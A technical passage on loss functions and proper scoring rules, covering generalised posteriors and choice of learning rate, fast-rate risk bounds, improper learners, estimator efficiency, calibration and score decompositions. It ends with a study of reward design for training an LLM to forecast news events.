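This equals the KL divergence of ν from the generalised posterior, plus a term that does not depend on ν, so the generalised posterior minimises it. They prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only a KL penalty makes updating on z₁ and then on z₂ give the same beliefs as updating on both together. If ℓ is the NLL and η = 1, the result is Bayes' rule. If the model class is also misspecified, the beliefs concern the KL projection of the true distribution.

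This argument does not determine η. With squared error, a very wide prior for the mean and the five outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1/(2ηn). At η = 1 its standard deviation is 0.32, whereas the usual standard error of the mean is 2.55. Measuring the outcomes in units a tenth as large multiplies every squared error by 100, so with the same η the posterior becomes ten times narrower relative to the data. η = 1 has a definite meaning for a likelihood, but other losses have no natural unit. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the posterior keeps its probabilistic meaning only if the weight of the loss is calibrated against the prior.

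### The dispute over η

Bissiri and colleagues describe several ways to set η without recommending one. One way is to choose η so that a single observation and the prior have the same expected loss before any data arrive. With squared error and a normal prior, the prior's expected loss is ½ and the observation's is ησ², so η = 1/(2σ²). If we estimate σ² from the five outcomes as 32.5, then η = 0.0154 and the posterior standard deviation is 2.55, which is the standard error. The method fails for a flat prior, whose expected loss is zero, and they advise against using it in that case.

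Others choose η so that the posterior is as wide as the sampling error of the estimate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes a proposal by Lyddon and colleagues from 2019, which does this by matching Fisher information. For a single parameter, let J be the average second derivative of the loss at the best model and V the variance of its first derivative. In large samples the posterior variance is about 1/(nηJ), and the variance of the estimate is about V/(nJ²). These are equal when

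η = J/V.

For squared error this is again 1/(2σ²). For the Poisson NLL fitted to counts whose variance is three times their mean, it is 1/3, so each observation gets a third of the weight that Bayes' rule would give it.

With several parameters, a single η may not be enough. If we estimate two means by the sum of their squared errors, and the variances are 1 and 100, the first mean needs η = 0.5 and the second η = 0.005. A single η can only rescale the whole posterior, so at least one mean will have the wrong uncertainty. In 2019, Syring and Martin proposed adjusting η by repeated simulation until the posterior intervals contain the best parameter as often as they should. More recent work, including the weighted-divergence paper, compares the slopes of log-densities.

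Another approach is to infer η from the data along with the model. The generalised posterior cannot do this alone, because η times the total loss is smallest at η = 0, so Bissiri and colleagues add a factor η^ξ. For the five outcomes, whose total squared error around the mean is 130, η^ξ exp(−130η) is highest at η = ξ/130. Setting ξ = 5/2 gives η = 0.0192, which corresponds to the Gaussian with the highest likelihood. But this ξ is n/2, the exponent of η in the Gaussian normalising constant, so choosing it reintroduces the likelihood that the method was supposed to avoid. *Generalized Bayesian Inference for Dynamic Random Dot Product Graphs* (2025), which models networks that change over time, explicitly interprets η as the precision of a Gaussian pseudo-likelihood and gives it a gamma prior. For the hinge loss, Z depends on the prediction, so no such constant is available and the analyst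 has to choose ξ by judgement.

In 2024, Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing η with a posterior predictive check when the loss is an NLL but the model may be wrong. For each η on a grid, one draws parameters from the posterior, simulates data from the model, and compares the log-likelihood of the simulated data under the drawn parameters with that of the real data at the posterior mean. The rule selects the smallest η whose p-value is at least 0.10. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) points out that in a Gaussian model with known variance and a flat prior, the p-value does not depend on η, because the posterior mean and the distribution of the simulated data around their own parameters are the same for every η. For the five outcomes, the p-value is 0.42 if the known variance is 26, so the rule selects the smallest η on the grid, however small that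 is. If the known variance is 1, the p-value is practically zero and no η passes.

These methods differ partly because they have different aims. A predictive check is meant to detect misfit, whereas matching the sampling error is meant to give honest uncertainty about the best model. The central condition provides a further reason for a small η, which concerns how fast the excess risk falls. For stating uncertainty, matching the sampling error seems the most defensible method because one can check it by simulation. However, it weakens the original justification for the generalised posterior, because an analyst who re-estimates η from each batch of data will generally reach different beliefs from one who sees all the data at once, and the coherence requirement was meant to rule this out.

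## Minimising a loss on a finite sample

The expected value of a strictly proper score is lowest at the true distribution, and that of a strictly consistent loss is lowest at the right feature of that distribution. A learner has only a sample, so a model can have a low average loss because it is good or because it happens to suit those particular examples.

The choice of model class F settles the approximation error, so only the estimation error depends on the sample. It is R(f̂) − R(f*), where f̂ is the model with the lowest empirical risk and f* is the best model in F, and we can write it as

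R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f*)] + [R̂(f*) − R(f*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no model has a lower empirical risk than f̂. So if every model's empirical risk is within ε of its true risk, the excess risk of f̂ is at most 2ε.

### A uniform bound for a finite class

Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss of one model on n independent examples differs from its risk by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). This holds for a model chosen before seeing the data. Since f̂ depends on the data, we need a statement about all N models in the class at once. The probability that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, here 2N exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

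ε = √(log(2N/δ) / (2n)).

For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the value of ε is √(10.6/20,000) = 0.023. With 95 per cent confidence, every model's average loss is within 0.023 of its risk, and the excess risk of the chosen model is at most 0.046.

The number of models has little effect on ε, because it appears inside a logarithm. A million models would raise ε only to 0.030. Halving ε takes four times as much data. For infinite classes, bounds use another measure of size in place of log N, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

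### Why the error can fall like 1/n

The uniform bound treats the sampling errors of f̂ and f* separately, although both errors come from the same examples. The relevant quantity is the excess loss L_f = ℓ_f − ℓ_f*. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) can select f over f* only if the average of L_f on the sample is zero or negative.

Take squared error and constant predictions, for outcomes with mean m and variance s². The prediction m + d has excess loss d² − 2d(y − m), with mean d² and standard deviation 2ds. Its average over n examples has standard deviation 2ds/√n, so this prediction has a good chance of beating m only if d² is at most about 2ds/√n, which means d² ≤ 4s²/n. Since d² is the excess risk, the error falls like 1/n. (The sample mean has an expected excess risk of exactly s²/n.)

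Under 0–1 loss, suppose the label is 1 with probability q, slightly above 0.5. Predicting 0 instead of 1 changes the loss on each example by 1 or −1, with mean 2q − 1. As q approaches 0.5, this mean shrinks to 0 but the standard deviation stays close to 1. At q = 0.55, a sample of 100 has a majority of zeros about 13 per cent of the time. With n examples, the learner can mistake which label is more likely whenever 2q − 1 is below about 1/√n, so the worst-case excess risk falls only like 1/√n.

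The Bernstein condition expresses the difference between these cases. It requires

E[L_f²] ≤ B (E[L_f])^β for every f in F,

with β between 0 and 1, and for small classes it gives a rate of about n^(−1/(2−β)). Squared error in the example has β = 1. Under 0–1 loss, β is also 1 if q is always at least 0.2 away from 0.5 and the class contains the best classifier. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) extends the condition to a learner that must do well on several groups at once. Each group has its own exponent, and a group with 1 per cent of the data learns at the rate for n/100 examples.

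Classification also has a 1/n rate when some model never makes a mistake. A model with error rate r makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most e^(−rn). By a union bound over 1,000 models, with 95 per cent confidence, any of them that makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples has an error rate of at most log(20,000)/10,000 = 0.001. For cases between this one and the general one, *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) gives bounds that combine a 1/n term with a 1/√n term that shrinks as the empirical error does.

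The rate depends on the model class as well as the loss. Squared error on yes-or-no outcomes with F = {0, 1} is the classification problem, which can be slow. If F is the whole interval from 0 to 1, it is fast. In *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, a 2026 paper on learning forecasts for use in optimisation, the requirement is that F be star-shaped around f*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of f* and another member f. Moving a fraction λ of the way from f* to f then changes the risk by

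2λE[(f − f*)(f* − Y)] + λ²E[(f − f*)²].

This cannot be negative for any small λ, so the first expectation is at least zero. At λ = 1, the excess risk of f is therefore at least E[(f − f*)²]. If predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then |L_f| ≤ 2|f − f*|, so E[L_f²] ≤ 4E[L_f]. The Bernstein condition therefore holds with β = 1, even if the class does not contain the true conditional mean.

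*Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) weakens the condition further by limiting the variance of the excess loss instead of its mean square. It also lets the best model used for comparison depend on the algorithm's output, which helps when several models tie for best. Its bound depends on the algorithm's stability instead of the size of the class. Stability here means how much the algorithm's loss can change when one training example changes.

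### The central condition

For bounded losses, van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, showed that most conditions for fast rates are special cases of one. The central condition holds if, for some η > 0,

E[exp(−η(ℓ_f(Z) − ℓ_f*(Z)))] ≤ 1 for every f in F.

These expectations multiply over n independent outcomes, so if T is f's total advantage over f*, the expectation of e^(ηT) is also at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that T ≥ A is at most e^(−ηA).

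For log loss with η = 1, the condition holds whenever the class contains the true density q. In that case f* has density q, and

E[exp(−(ℓ_f(Z) − ℓ_f*(Z)))] = E[p_f(Z)/q(Z)],

which is at most 1, as in the proof that the KL divergence is never negative. For example, the probability that a given wrong model makes the data 20 times as likely as the true model does is at most 1/20.

To get a fast rate for losses between 0 and 1, van Erven and colleagues prove that the central condition implies

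E[exp(−(η/2)L_f)] ≤ exp(−0.21 min(η, 1) E[L_f]).

The probability that f does at least as well as f* on n examples is therefore at most exp(−0.21 min(η, 1) n E[L_f]). Summing over the N models and rounding 1/0.21 up to 5 shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk of f̂ ≤ 5 max(1, 1/η) (log N + log(1/δ)) / n.

Suppose the 1,000 models are forecasters judged by the Brier score (p − y)², and one of them always gives the true probability q. A forecast of q + d has excess loss d² − 2d(y − q). By Hoeffding's lemma, E[exp(t(Y − q))] ≤ exp(t²/8) for an outcome Y between 0 and 1 with mean q. Setting t = 2ηd shows that the expectation in the central condition is at most exp(η²d²/2 − ηd²), which is at most 1 when η ≤ 2. For 10,000 examples, the resulting bound is 5 × 9.9/10,000 = 0.005, compared with 0.046 from the uniform bound. For a million examples, the bounds are 0.00005 and 0.0046.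 If the condition held only at η = 0.1, the bound for 10,000 examples would be 0.050, slightly worse than the uniform one.

### Exp-concavity and mixability

A loss is η-exp-concave if exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the prediction. For a smooth loss h, this means ηh′² ≤ h″. Log loss is exp-concave at η = 1 because exp(−loss) is the probability itself. The Brier score is exp-concave for η up to ½.

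Mixability, which we met as a convexity property of superprediction sets, is weaker. For any mixture of models, it requires a single prediction whose loss on every outcome is at most

−(1/η) log(the average of exp(−ηℓ_f) over the mixture).

Exp-concavity requires the average prediction to achieve this, while mixability only requires that some prediction does, which is why the Brier score is mixable up to η = 2.

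Unlike the central condition, neither property depends on the data distribution. Van Erven and colleagues connect them by proving that, if F has a best model f*, the central condition holds exactly when, for every mixture, the risk of f* is no higher than the expected value of the expression above. The central condition follows if the loss is η-mixable and the class is as good as its convex hull (all weighted averages of its members). Exp-concave losses on convex classes are the simplest case.

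For log loss at η = 1, the expression above is the loss of the mixture density, so the condition means that no mixture of models predicts better than the best single model. This holds if the class contains the true distribution or all mixtures of its members.

It can fail badly otherwise. Take the earlier distribution with equal peaks at −3 and 3, and let F contain every Gaussian with variance 1. The best single model has mean 0, but the even mixture of the Gaussians centred on the peaks is the truth, so the condition fails at η = 1. For a Gaussian with mean μ, the expectation in the condition is

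cosh(3ημ) exp(η²μ²/2 − ημ²/2) ≤ exp(5η²μ² − ημ²/2),

which is at most 1 when η ≤ 0.1. No larger η works for μ near zero. When the truth is itself Gaussian, Grünwald and Mehta prove that the limit is the model's variance divided by the true variance. The same formula gives 1/10 here. It is also the η that matched a generalised posterior to the sampling error.

Logistic loss can be exp-concave with a constant η so small that the resulting risk bound is weak. At margin m, the condition ηh′² ≤ h″ becomes η ≤ e^m, so if the model's outputs range from −5 to 5, η must be at most e^(−5) ≈ 0.0067. Mahdavi and Jin (2014), in *Excess Risk Bounds for Exponentially Concave Losses*, prove that ERM over linear models with d bounded weights has an excess risk of order d log n/n with high probability. They assume that the loss has a noticeable slope at the best weights, and the constant in their bound can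 grow with 1/η.

### When the loss has no upper limit

The central condition limits how much better than f* a bad model can appear on a sample, but not how much worse its risk can be. For unbounded losses we need both limits. Suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss and F contains every probability from 0 to 1. The central condition holds for log loss at η = 1 because F contains the true distribution. But n tosses are all tails with probability 2^(−n), and maximum likelihood then gives heads a probability of zero, which has infinite risk, so the expected excess risk is infinite for every n.

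The central condition still controls a bounded measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance, which equals 2(1 − ∫√(pq)) and falls like 1/n in this example. To control the excess risk as well, Grünwald and Mehta add the witness condition. For some u > 0 and some c between 0 and 1, it requires

E[L_f · 1{L_f ≤ u}] ≥ c E[L_f] for every f in F,

so that a fixed share of each model's excess risk survives when we ignore excess losses above u. Their example of a failure has a model f* that always loses 1 and, for each whole number j, a model that loses 2j with probability 1/j and nothing otherwise. Every such model has an excess risk of 1, but when j is a million, a sample of 1,000 contains a loss only about once in 1,000 samples. In the other samples, the bad model looks perfect.

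If the excess loss never exceeds u, the condition holds with c = 1. For a fair coin and probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, u is log 50 = 3.9. Grünwald and Mehta's result then gives an excess risk of at most u + 2 = 5.9 times the squared Hellinger distance. This factor grows only logarithmically as the smallest allowed probability shrinks. If the excess loss is unbounded but large values are exponentially rare, the rate worsens by only a factor of log n.

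Cortes and colleagues instead assume a finite moment of the loss, such as its mean square, and give full proofs because they found earlier ones, including Vapnik's, incorrect or incomplete. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) requires an upper limit on each model's loss but no single limit for all models. This condition covers the cross-entropy of a network on bounded inputs, where larger weights can produce larger losses.

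### Two samples that defeat plain minimisation

The average logistic loss can have no minimum, even though the canonical link makes it convex. Suppose some weight vector w classifies every training example correctly. Doubling w doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so as the weights grow without limit, the average loss approaches zero without reaching it, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Such a w always exists if the inputs are linearly independent, because we can then solve w · xᵢ = yᵢ for every example, whatever the labels.

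For example, let x be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let the label have the same sign as x 90 per cent of the time, and let f_w(x) = wx. In a sample of ten examples, every label has the same sign as its x with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The average loss on such a sample falls from 0.127 at w = 2 to 0.00005 at w = 10. The true risk is lowest at w = log 9 ≈ 2.2, where it is 0.325, and rises to 1.00 at w = 10.

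The other failure can occur even in a model with no inputs. An event with probability 0.01 is absent from 37 per cent of samples of size 100. Maximum likelihood then gives it probability zero, and the log loss is infinite the first time it happens. Minimising the Brier score gives the same estimate, but the excess risk under that score is only 0.0001. Both scores are proper, but this does not prevent the zero estimate, because the sample contains no evidence that the event can happen.

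Adding a penalty of 0.01w² to the average loss of the ten examples restores the minimum, at w = 2.8, which gives a probability of 0.94. Limiting the size of the weights also restores a minimum. For the rare event, Laplace's rule adds one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence, so k occurrences in n trials give an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). With none in 100, the estimate is 1/102, or 0.0098. In each case, the analyst has to choose the strength of the correction, and the sample alone does not determine the right choice.

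### Predictors from outside the model class

Learning theorists call a learner proper if it always returns a member of F, as maximum likelihood does, and improper if it may return something else. This sense of "proper" is unrelated to proper scoring rules, and an improper learner can minimise a proper score.

Choosing a predictor outside F can help because a mixture of models in F may predict better than any one of them. If F contains only the forecasts 0.2 and 0.8 for a fair coin, both have a log risk of 0.916, while their average, 0.5, has a risk of 0.693.

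Mourtada and Gaïffas (2020), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, propose an improper learner called the Sample Minmax Predictor. For a new input x, it does the following:

1. For each possible label y, add the imaginary example (x, y) to the data and refit the model.
2. Record the probability that the refitted model gives to y.
3. Divide these numbers by their sum, so that they form a distribution.

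For an event with k occurrences in n trials, the two refits give (k + 1)/(n + 1) and (n − k + 1)/(n + 1), and dividing each by their sum gives Laplace's rule. In the separable example at x = 1, adding a positive label leaves the data separable, so the refit gives that label probability 1 in the limit. Adding a negative label instead gives the negative label probability 1/11. After normalising, the predicted probability of a positive label is 1/(1 + 1/11) = 0.917, which is close to the true 0.9 without any penalty.

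In logistic regression with d weights, suppose the inputs have length at most R and we compare against weight vectors of length at most B. Without further assumptions, no proper learner can guarantee a better rate than the smaller of BR/√n and de^(BR)/n. A penalised version of the Sample Minmax Predictor achieves (d + B²R²)/n, up to a constant. With d = 10 and BR = 5, de^(BR) is about 1,480 and d + B²R² is 35. The guarantee holds even if the logistic model is wrong. Each prediction requires only two logistic regressions, whereas Bayesian methods with similar guarantees have to sample from a posterior.

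These guarantees are for the excess risk averaged over samples. An improper learner can beat f*, so its excess risk can be negative on some samples and offset large positive values on others. Audibert showed that exponential weighting, which averages the models with weights that shrink exponentially with their past losses, has an average excess risk of order 1/n, but its excess risk can be of order 1/√n with a probability that is not small.

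van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, correct this by changing the loss during learning. They score each model at the midpoint between its prediction and the learner's current one, and average the learner's successive predictors at the end. For a loss that is α-exp-concave, with losses that differ by at most m, the excess risk with N models is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

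(2 log N/α + 8 max(m, 1/α) log(1/δ)) / n.

For 1,000 forecasters under the Brier score, with 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, this bound is 0.0076. That is slightly weaker than the 0.005 bound for ERM, but it holds even if no forecaster is right. ERM has no such general guarantee, because a finite class is not convex.

### How precise the estimate is

When the model has smooth parameters and the sample is large, we can calculate the error instead of bounding it. Let θ̂ minimise the average loss and θ* the risk. The average slope of the loss is zero at θ̂, and a first-order expansion around θ* gives

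θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ × (average slope of the loss at θ*),

where H is the expected matrix of second derivatives. If G is the covariance matrix of the slope for one example, then

covariance of θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, and expected excess risk ≈ trace(H⁻¹G)/(2n).

G and H are the matrix versions of the V and J used earlier to choose η. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the model is right, G and H both equal the Fisher information I. For one parameter, this is because the second derivative of −log p is (p′/p)² − p″/p, and the p″/p term has expectation zero since p always integrates to 1. The covariance is then I⁻¹/n, and the expected excess risk is d/(2n) for any such model with d parameters.

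No other proper score does better when the model is right. Let S′ and S″ be the derivatives of the score with respect to a single parameter θ, and let u be the derivative of log p_θ. Properness means that E[S′] = 0 when the outcomes follow p_θ. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ, which changes both the score and the distribution, gives

E[S″] + E[S′u] = 0.

So H = −E[S′u], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality H² ≤ E[S′²]E[u²] = G × I. Therefore G/H² ≥ 1/I, with equality only when S′ is a multiple of u, as it is for the log score.

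Minimising the Brier score instead of log loss can give a much less precise estimate. Suppose x is 1 or 3 with equal probability and the true model is logistic with output wx and w = 1. The variance of the estimate of w, multiplied by n, is 3.32 under log loss and 5.18 under the Brier score, so the Brier score needs about 56 per cent more data for the same precision. The Brier score gives little weight to the examples at x = 3, where the true probability is 0.95, although they contain most of the information about w.

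When the model is wrong, G and H differ. In the example with two peaks and Gaussians of variance 1, H = 1 and G = 10, so the expected excess risk is 5/n instead of 0.5/n. Mourtada and Gaïffas call trace(H⁻¹G) the effective dimension and note that it can typically be arbitrarily large. Proper learners in general have the same weakness.

NLL also loses its guarantee of being the most efficient loss when the model is misspecified. Suppose an analyst fits a Gaussian with a fixed variance, but the data follow a Laplace distribution with scale b. Minimising the Gaussian NLL gives the sample mean, whose variance is 2b²/n, while minimising absolute error gives the sample median, whose variance is about b²/n. Absolute error therefore needs only about half as much data for the same precision. If the data are Gaussian, the median needs about 57 per cent more data than the mean. We can compare the two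 estimators directly only because both distributions are symmetric, so the mean and median are equal.

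## Choosing among proper losses when the model is imperfect

If a model class contains the true distribution and data are plentiful, every strictly proper loss leads to the same forecasts, and log loss's only advantage is that it estimates them most precisely. Most model classes do not contain the true distribution, so the choice of loss determines where the fitted model's errors fall.

For the earlier event with probability 0.01, a forecast of 0 has an excess Brier score of 0.0001 but an infinite log loss. A forecast of 0.05 has an excess Brier score of 0.0016 and an excess log loss of 0.025, so 0 is better under the Brier score and 0.05 is better under log loss.

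The two scores disagree because they weight costs differently. A forecast of 0 misleads only the fruit growers who could protect their crop for less than 0.01 of its value, while a forecast of 0.05 misleads those whose cost lies between 0.01 and 0.05. The Brier score weights all costs equally, so the wider range gives 0.05 the larger penalty. The log score's weight is close to 1/c for small c, and the integral of (0.01 − c)/c from 0 to 0.01 is infinite, so a forecast of 0 has an infinite penalty. But a forecast of 0.001 has an excess log loss of only 0.014, and among forecasts that are too low, only those below about 0.0003 do worse than 0.05.

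If one forecast lies between the true probability and another forecast, no proper loss ranks it as worse, because every grower it misleads is also misled by the other. For a single event, proper losses can therefore rank two forecasts differently only when the forecasts lie on opposite sides of the true probability.

The best forecasts under different proper losses can differ more when there are several inputs, because a model can trade an error at one input for an error at another. Suppose two equally common inputs, A and B, have true probabilities 0.01 and 0.4, and the model must always give B exactly twice the probability of A. The Brier score is lowest when the forecasts are 0.162 and 0.324, and log loss is lowest when they are 0.144 and 0.288. Minimising log loss gives a smaller error at A and a larger one at B because log loss weights errors at A more heavily.

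### Fitting the weight to the decision

An analyst who knows how the forecasts will be used can choose a weight function to suit that use. Buja and colleagues proposed the beta family for this purpose, with w(c) proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score up to a constant, setting α = 2 and β = 8 puts the greatest weight at c = 0.125, and setting α = β = 8 concentrates the weight around 0.5.

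Causal inference is one case where the loss's weight function can be derived. To estimate the effect of a non-randomised treatment, researchers often weight each treated person by 1/e and each untreated person by 1/(1 − e), where e is the person's estimated probability of treatment given their characteristics. If the true probability is 0.01, an estimate of 0.005 doubles a treated person's weight from 100 to 200. If the true probability is 0.5, underestimating it by the same amount raises the weight only from 2 to about 2.02.

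Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*, bound the mean squared error of the estimated treatment effect and use the curvature of that bound as the weight:

w(p) = 2/p² + 2/(1 − p)² + 2/p³ + 2/(1 − p)³.

The loss's weight is 48 at p = 0.5 and about 2 million at p = 0.01, whereas the log score's weight rises from 4 to 101. With the usual logistic link, the slope of such a loss grows like 1/p² as p approaches zero. The canonical link is used instead because it brings the slope back to p − y, but it requires solving a quartic equation for every output.

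They compared the tailored loss with log loss on 4,802 real records, using 32 simulated ways of assigning treatments and outcomes and three estimators of the treatment effect. Of the 96 comparisons for each type of model, the tailored loss gave a lower error in 95 with a neural network and in 62 with boosted trees. The gains were largest where many true probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They acknowledge that the method matches the error bound only near the true probability. When the event happens, the loss includes the term −2/(1 − p), which falls without limit as p approaches 1, so the average loss has no lower bound on a training set that the model can classify perfectly.

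The Brier score can favour a forecast whose top-ranked class is wrong over one whose top-ranked class is right, which is a problem when getting that class right is what matters. With three classes, the forecast (0.51, 0.49, 0) is wrong if the second class occurs, and it scores 0.52. The forecast (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is right if the first class occurs, but it scores 0.65, which is worse. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, works out how large a penalty on misclassified cases must be to prevent this. With m classes, a correct forecast scores at most 1 − 1/m and an incorrect one at least ½, so any penalty above ½ − 1/m is enough. The penalised score is still strictly proper, because the penalty is a multiple of 0–1 loss. When Ahmadian tested the penalty for choosing which version of a classifier to keep, larger penalties went with better classifiers in four ten-class settings, but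 the trend could not be distinguished from noise and did not appear with 47 classes.

### The reply on behalf of log loss

Analysts often do not know who will use a forecast. Painsky and Wornell (2018) argue in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* that log loss is then the safe choice, because a small excess log loss guarantees a small excess under many other losses for yes-or-no events.

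The weight function gives a short proof. Suppose that for some constant K,

w(c) ≤ K/(c(1 − c)) for every c.

The excess loss with weight w and the excess log loss are integrals over the same decisions, so the first is at most K times the second, where K is the maximum of w(c)c(1 − c). For the Brier score, the maximum is at c = 0.5, which gives K = ½. Painsky and Wornell prove that a constant of w(½)/2 is enough for every smooth proper loss that is convex in the forecast p. Convexity matters because it stops the weight from growing faster than 1/c as c approaches 0, or faster than 1/(1 − c) as c approaches 1.

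This condition excludes some losses that people use. The tailored weight for treatment effects grows like 1/c³, so a low log loss does not guarantee an accurate treatment effect. Painsky and Wornell include boosting loss among their examples, but its weight grows like c^(−3/2), so no constant multiple of the excess log loss bounds the excess boosting loss. If the true probability is 0.01 and the forecast is one in a million, the excess log loss is 0.08 and the excess boosting loss is 9.8.

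The guarantee is also only an upper bound. In the example with inputs A and B, the model with the lowest log loss has an average excess log loss of 0.073, so its excess Brier score is at most 0.037. Its actual excess Brier score is 0.0152, close to the 0.0144 of the model that minimises the Brier score directly, but the bound alone would have allowed a much worse result. A small excess Brier score does not limit the excess log loss, since the forecast of 0 had a tiny excess Brier score and an infinite excess log loss.

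### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A forecaster can go wrong by stating probabilities that do not match observed frequencies, or by failing to tell one case from another. A proper score penalises both, and we can separate them. Group the cases by their forecast S, let C be the frequency of the event within each group, and let r be its overall frequency. Then

average score = H(r) − E[d(r, C)] + E[d(S, C)].

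The first term, uncertainty, is the score from always forecasting r. The second, discrimination, is the improvement from separating cases with different frequencies. The third, miscalibration, is the loss added by stating S when the frequency is C.

This holds because the average score within a group is H(C) + d(S, C). By the definition of the divergence, H(C) is the expected score of the forecast r in that group minus d(r, C). Averaged over all groups, the expected score of r is H(r). *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) states the result for any proper loss with finitely many labels, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) extends the idea beyond classification.

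Suppose two kinds of day are equally common, and it rains on 10 per cent of one kind and 50 per cent of the other. The overall frequency of rain is 0.3, so uncertainty is 0.21 under the Brier score and 0.611 under the log score.

| Forecasts on the two kinds of day | Brier discrimination | Brier miscalibration | Brier score | Log miscalibration | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.611 |
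| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.509 |
| 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.0225 | 0.193 | 0.060 | 0.569 |
| 0.001 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0049 | 0.175 | 0.183 | 0.692 |

The last three forecasters have the same discrimination, because they all separate the two kinds of day. The timid forecaster in the third row does better than the overconfident one in the fourth under the log score, but worse under the Brier score. Under the log score, the overconfident forecaster does worse than someone who says 0.3 every day.

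Calibration alone is a weak indicator of whether a forecast is useful. The forecaster in the first row is perfectly calibrated but ignores the kind of day, which raises its Brier score by 0.04. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this increase the grouping term. It measures the information a model discards when it turns its inputs into a forecast.

The distinction matters because analysts often recalibrate a finished model by fitting a function that converts its forecasts into better ones. Replacing 0.25 with 0.1 and 0.35 with 0.5 turns the third forecaster into the second, but no such function helps the first forecaster, who gives the same forecast on both kinds of day.

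Averaging calibrated forecasts can create miscalibration. Suppose an event has an even chance, and two forecasters each see a separate clue that is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When both clues point to the event, each forecaster gives it a probability of 0.8, so their average is also 0.8, but the true probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94.

### When minimising a proper loss gives calibration

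Minimising a proper loss can leave a model miscalibrated, as with the model that had to give B twice the probability of A. Even with unlimited data, minimising log loss makes it forecast 0.144 at A, where the event happens 1 per cent of the time, and 0.288 at B, where it happens 40 per cent of the time. Recalibration would remove this miscalibration, but the recalibrated model would no longer give B twice the probability of A.

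If the class contained every recalibrated version of each of its models, the best model would have to be calibrated, since otherwise a recalibrated version would have a lower loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a more practical version that considers only Lipschitz adjustments, whose output cannot change much faster than their input. If no such adjustment reduces a model's expected loss by much, the model is nearly calibrated in a sense that tolerates small changes in the forecasts. The converse also holds.

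Błasiok and colleagues think that well-trained deep networks plausibly satisfy the condition, which would explain why some are calibrated without special effort. But the condition concerns the expected loss. A network that has memorised its training labels cannot lower its training loss by adjusting its forecasts, yet it may still be far too confident on new examples.

Miscalibration also arises when the training labels come from the wrong distribution. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, trained small networks on images of handwritten digits after replacing 40 per cent of the training labels with a different digit chosen at random. Even a clear image then has only a 60 per cent chance of carrying the right label, so a proper loss encourages a forecast of 60 per cent for the correct digit. On clean test labels, the networks trained with cross-entropy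 were 91.5 per cent accurate but severely underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.39. Mean absolute error, which is improper and pushes forecasts towards certainty, gave 92.6 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. It did better here because its bias happened to cancel the bias in the labels.

Sarkar mainly asked whether a better-designed proper loss could outperform cross-entropy. One candidate is a Brier score with a matrix of weights, which can penalise confusing two similar classes differently from confusing two dissimilar ones. It classified 96.7 per cent of the clean digits correctly, compared with 96.3 per cent for cross-entropy, a difference well within the variation between the five runs. When Sarkar relabelled 40 per cent of the training digits as the next digit up, the gap was larger, at 73.4 per cent against 69.8, but so was the variation. With five runs per loss,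 the smallest p-value the test could produce was 0.0625, and Sarkar does not claim that the loss is better in general.

### Five scores for training a forecaster

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on forecasting, the task proper scores were invented for. The researchers trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, such as whether an election candidate would win or whether inflation would pass a given level, and changed only the score used as the reward. The five scores were log, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8).

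The data were 8,041 yes-or-no questions about events between July 2024 and January 2026, with 965 kept for testing. As in *Future-as-Label* (2026), an earlier study that used the log score as a reward, the model was given only news from before a cutoff date, and a separate system determined the outcome from later reports. The model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability.

Training used reinforcement learning. For each question the model produced eight answers, and each update made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The standard version of this algorithm, GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it interferes with the incentive for honest forecasts. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a group contains two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecast of 0.6 has the better expected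 Brier score. After division by the standard deviation, however, whichever forecast scores better on the actual outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1. The forecast of 0.9 gets +1 whenever the event happens, which is 70 per cent of the time, so training would favour it.

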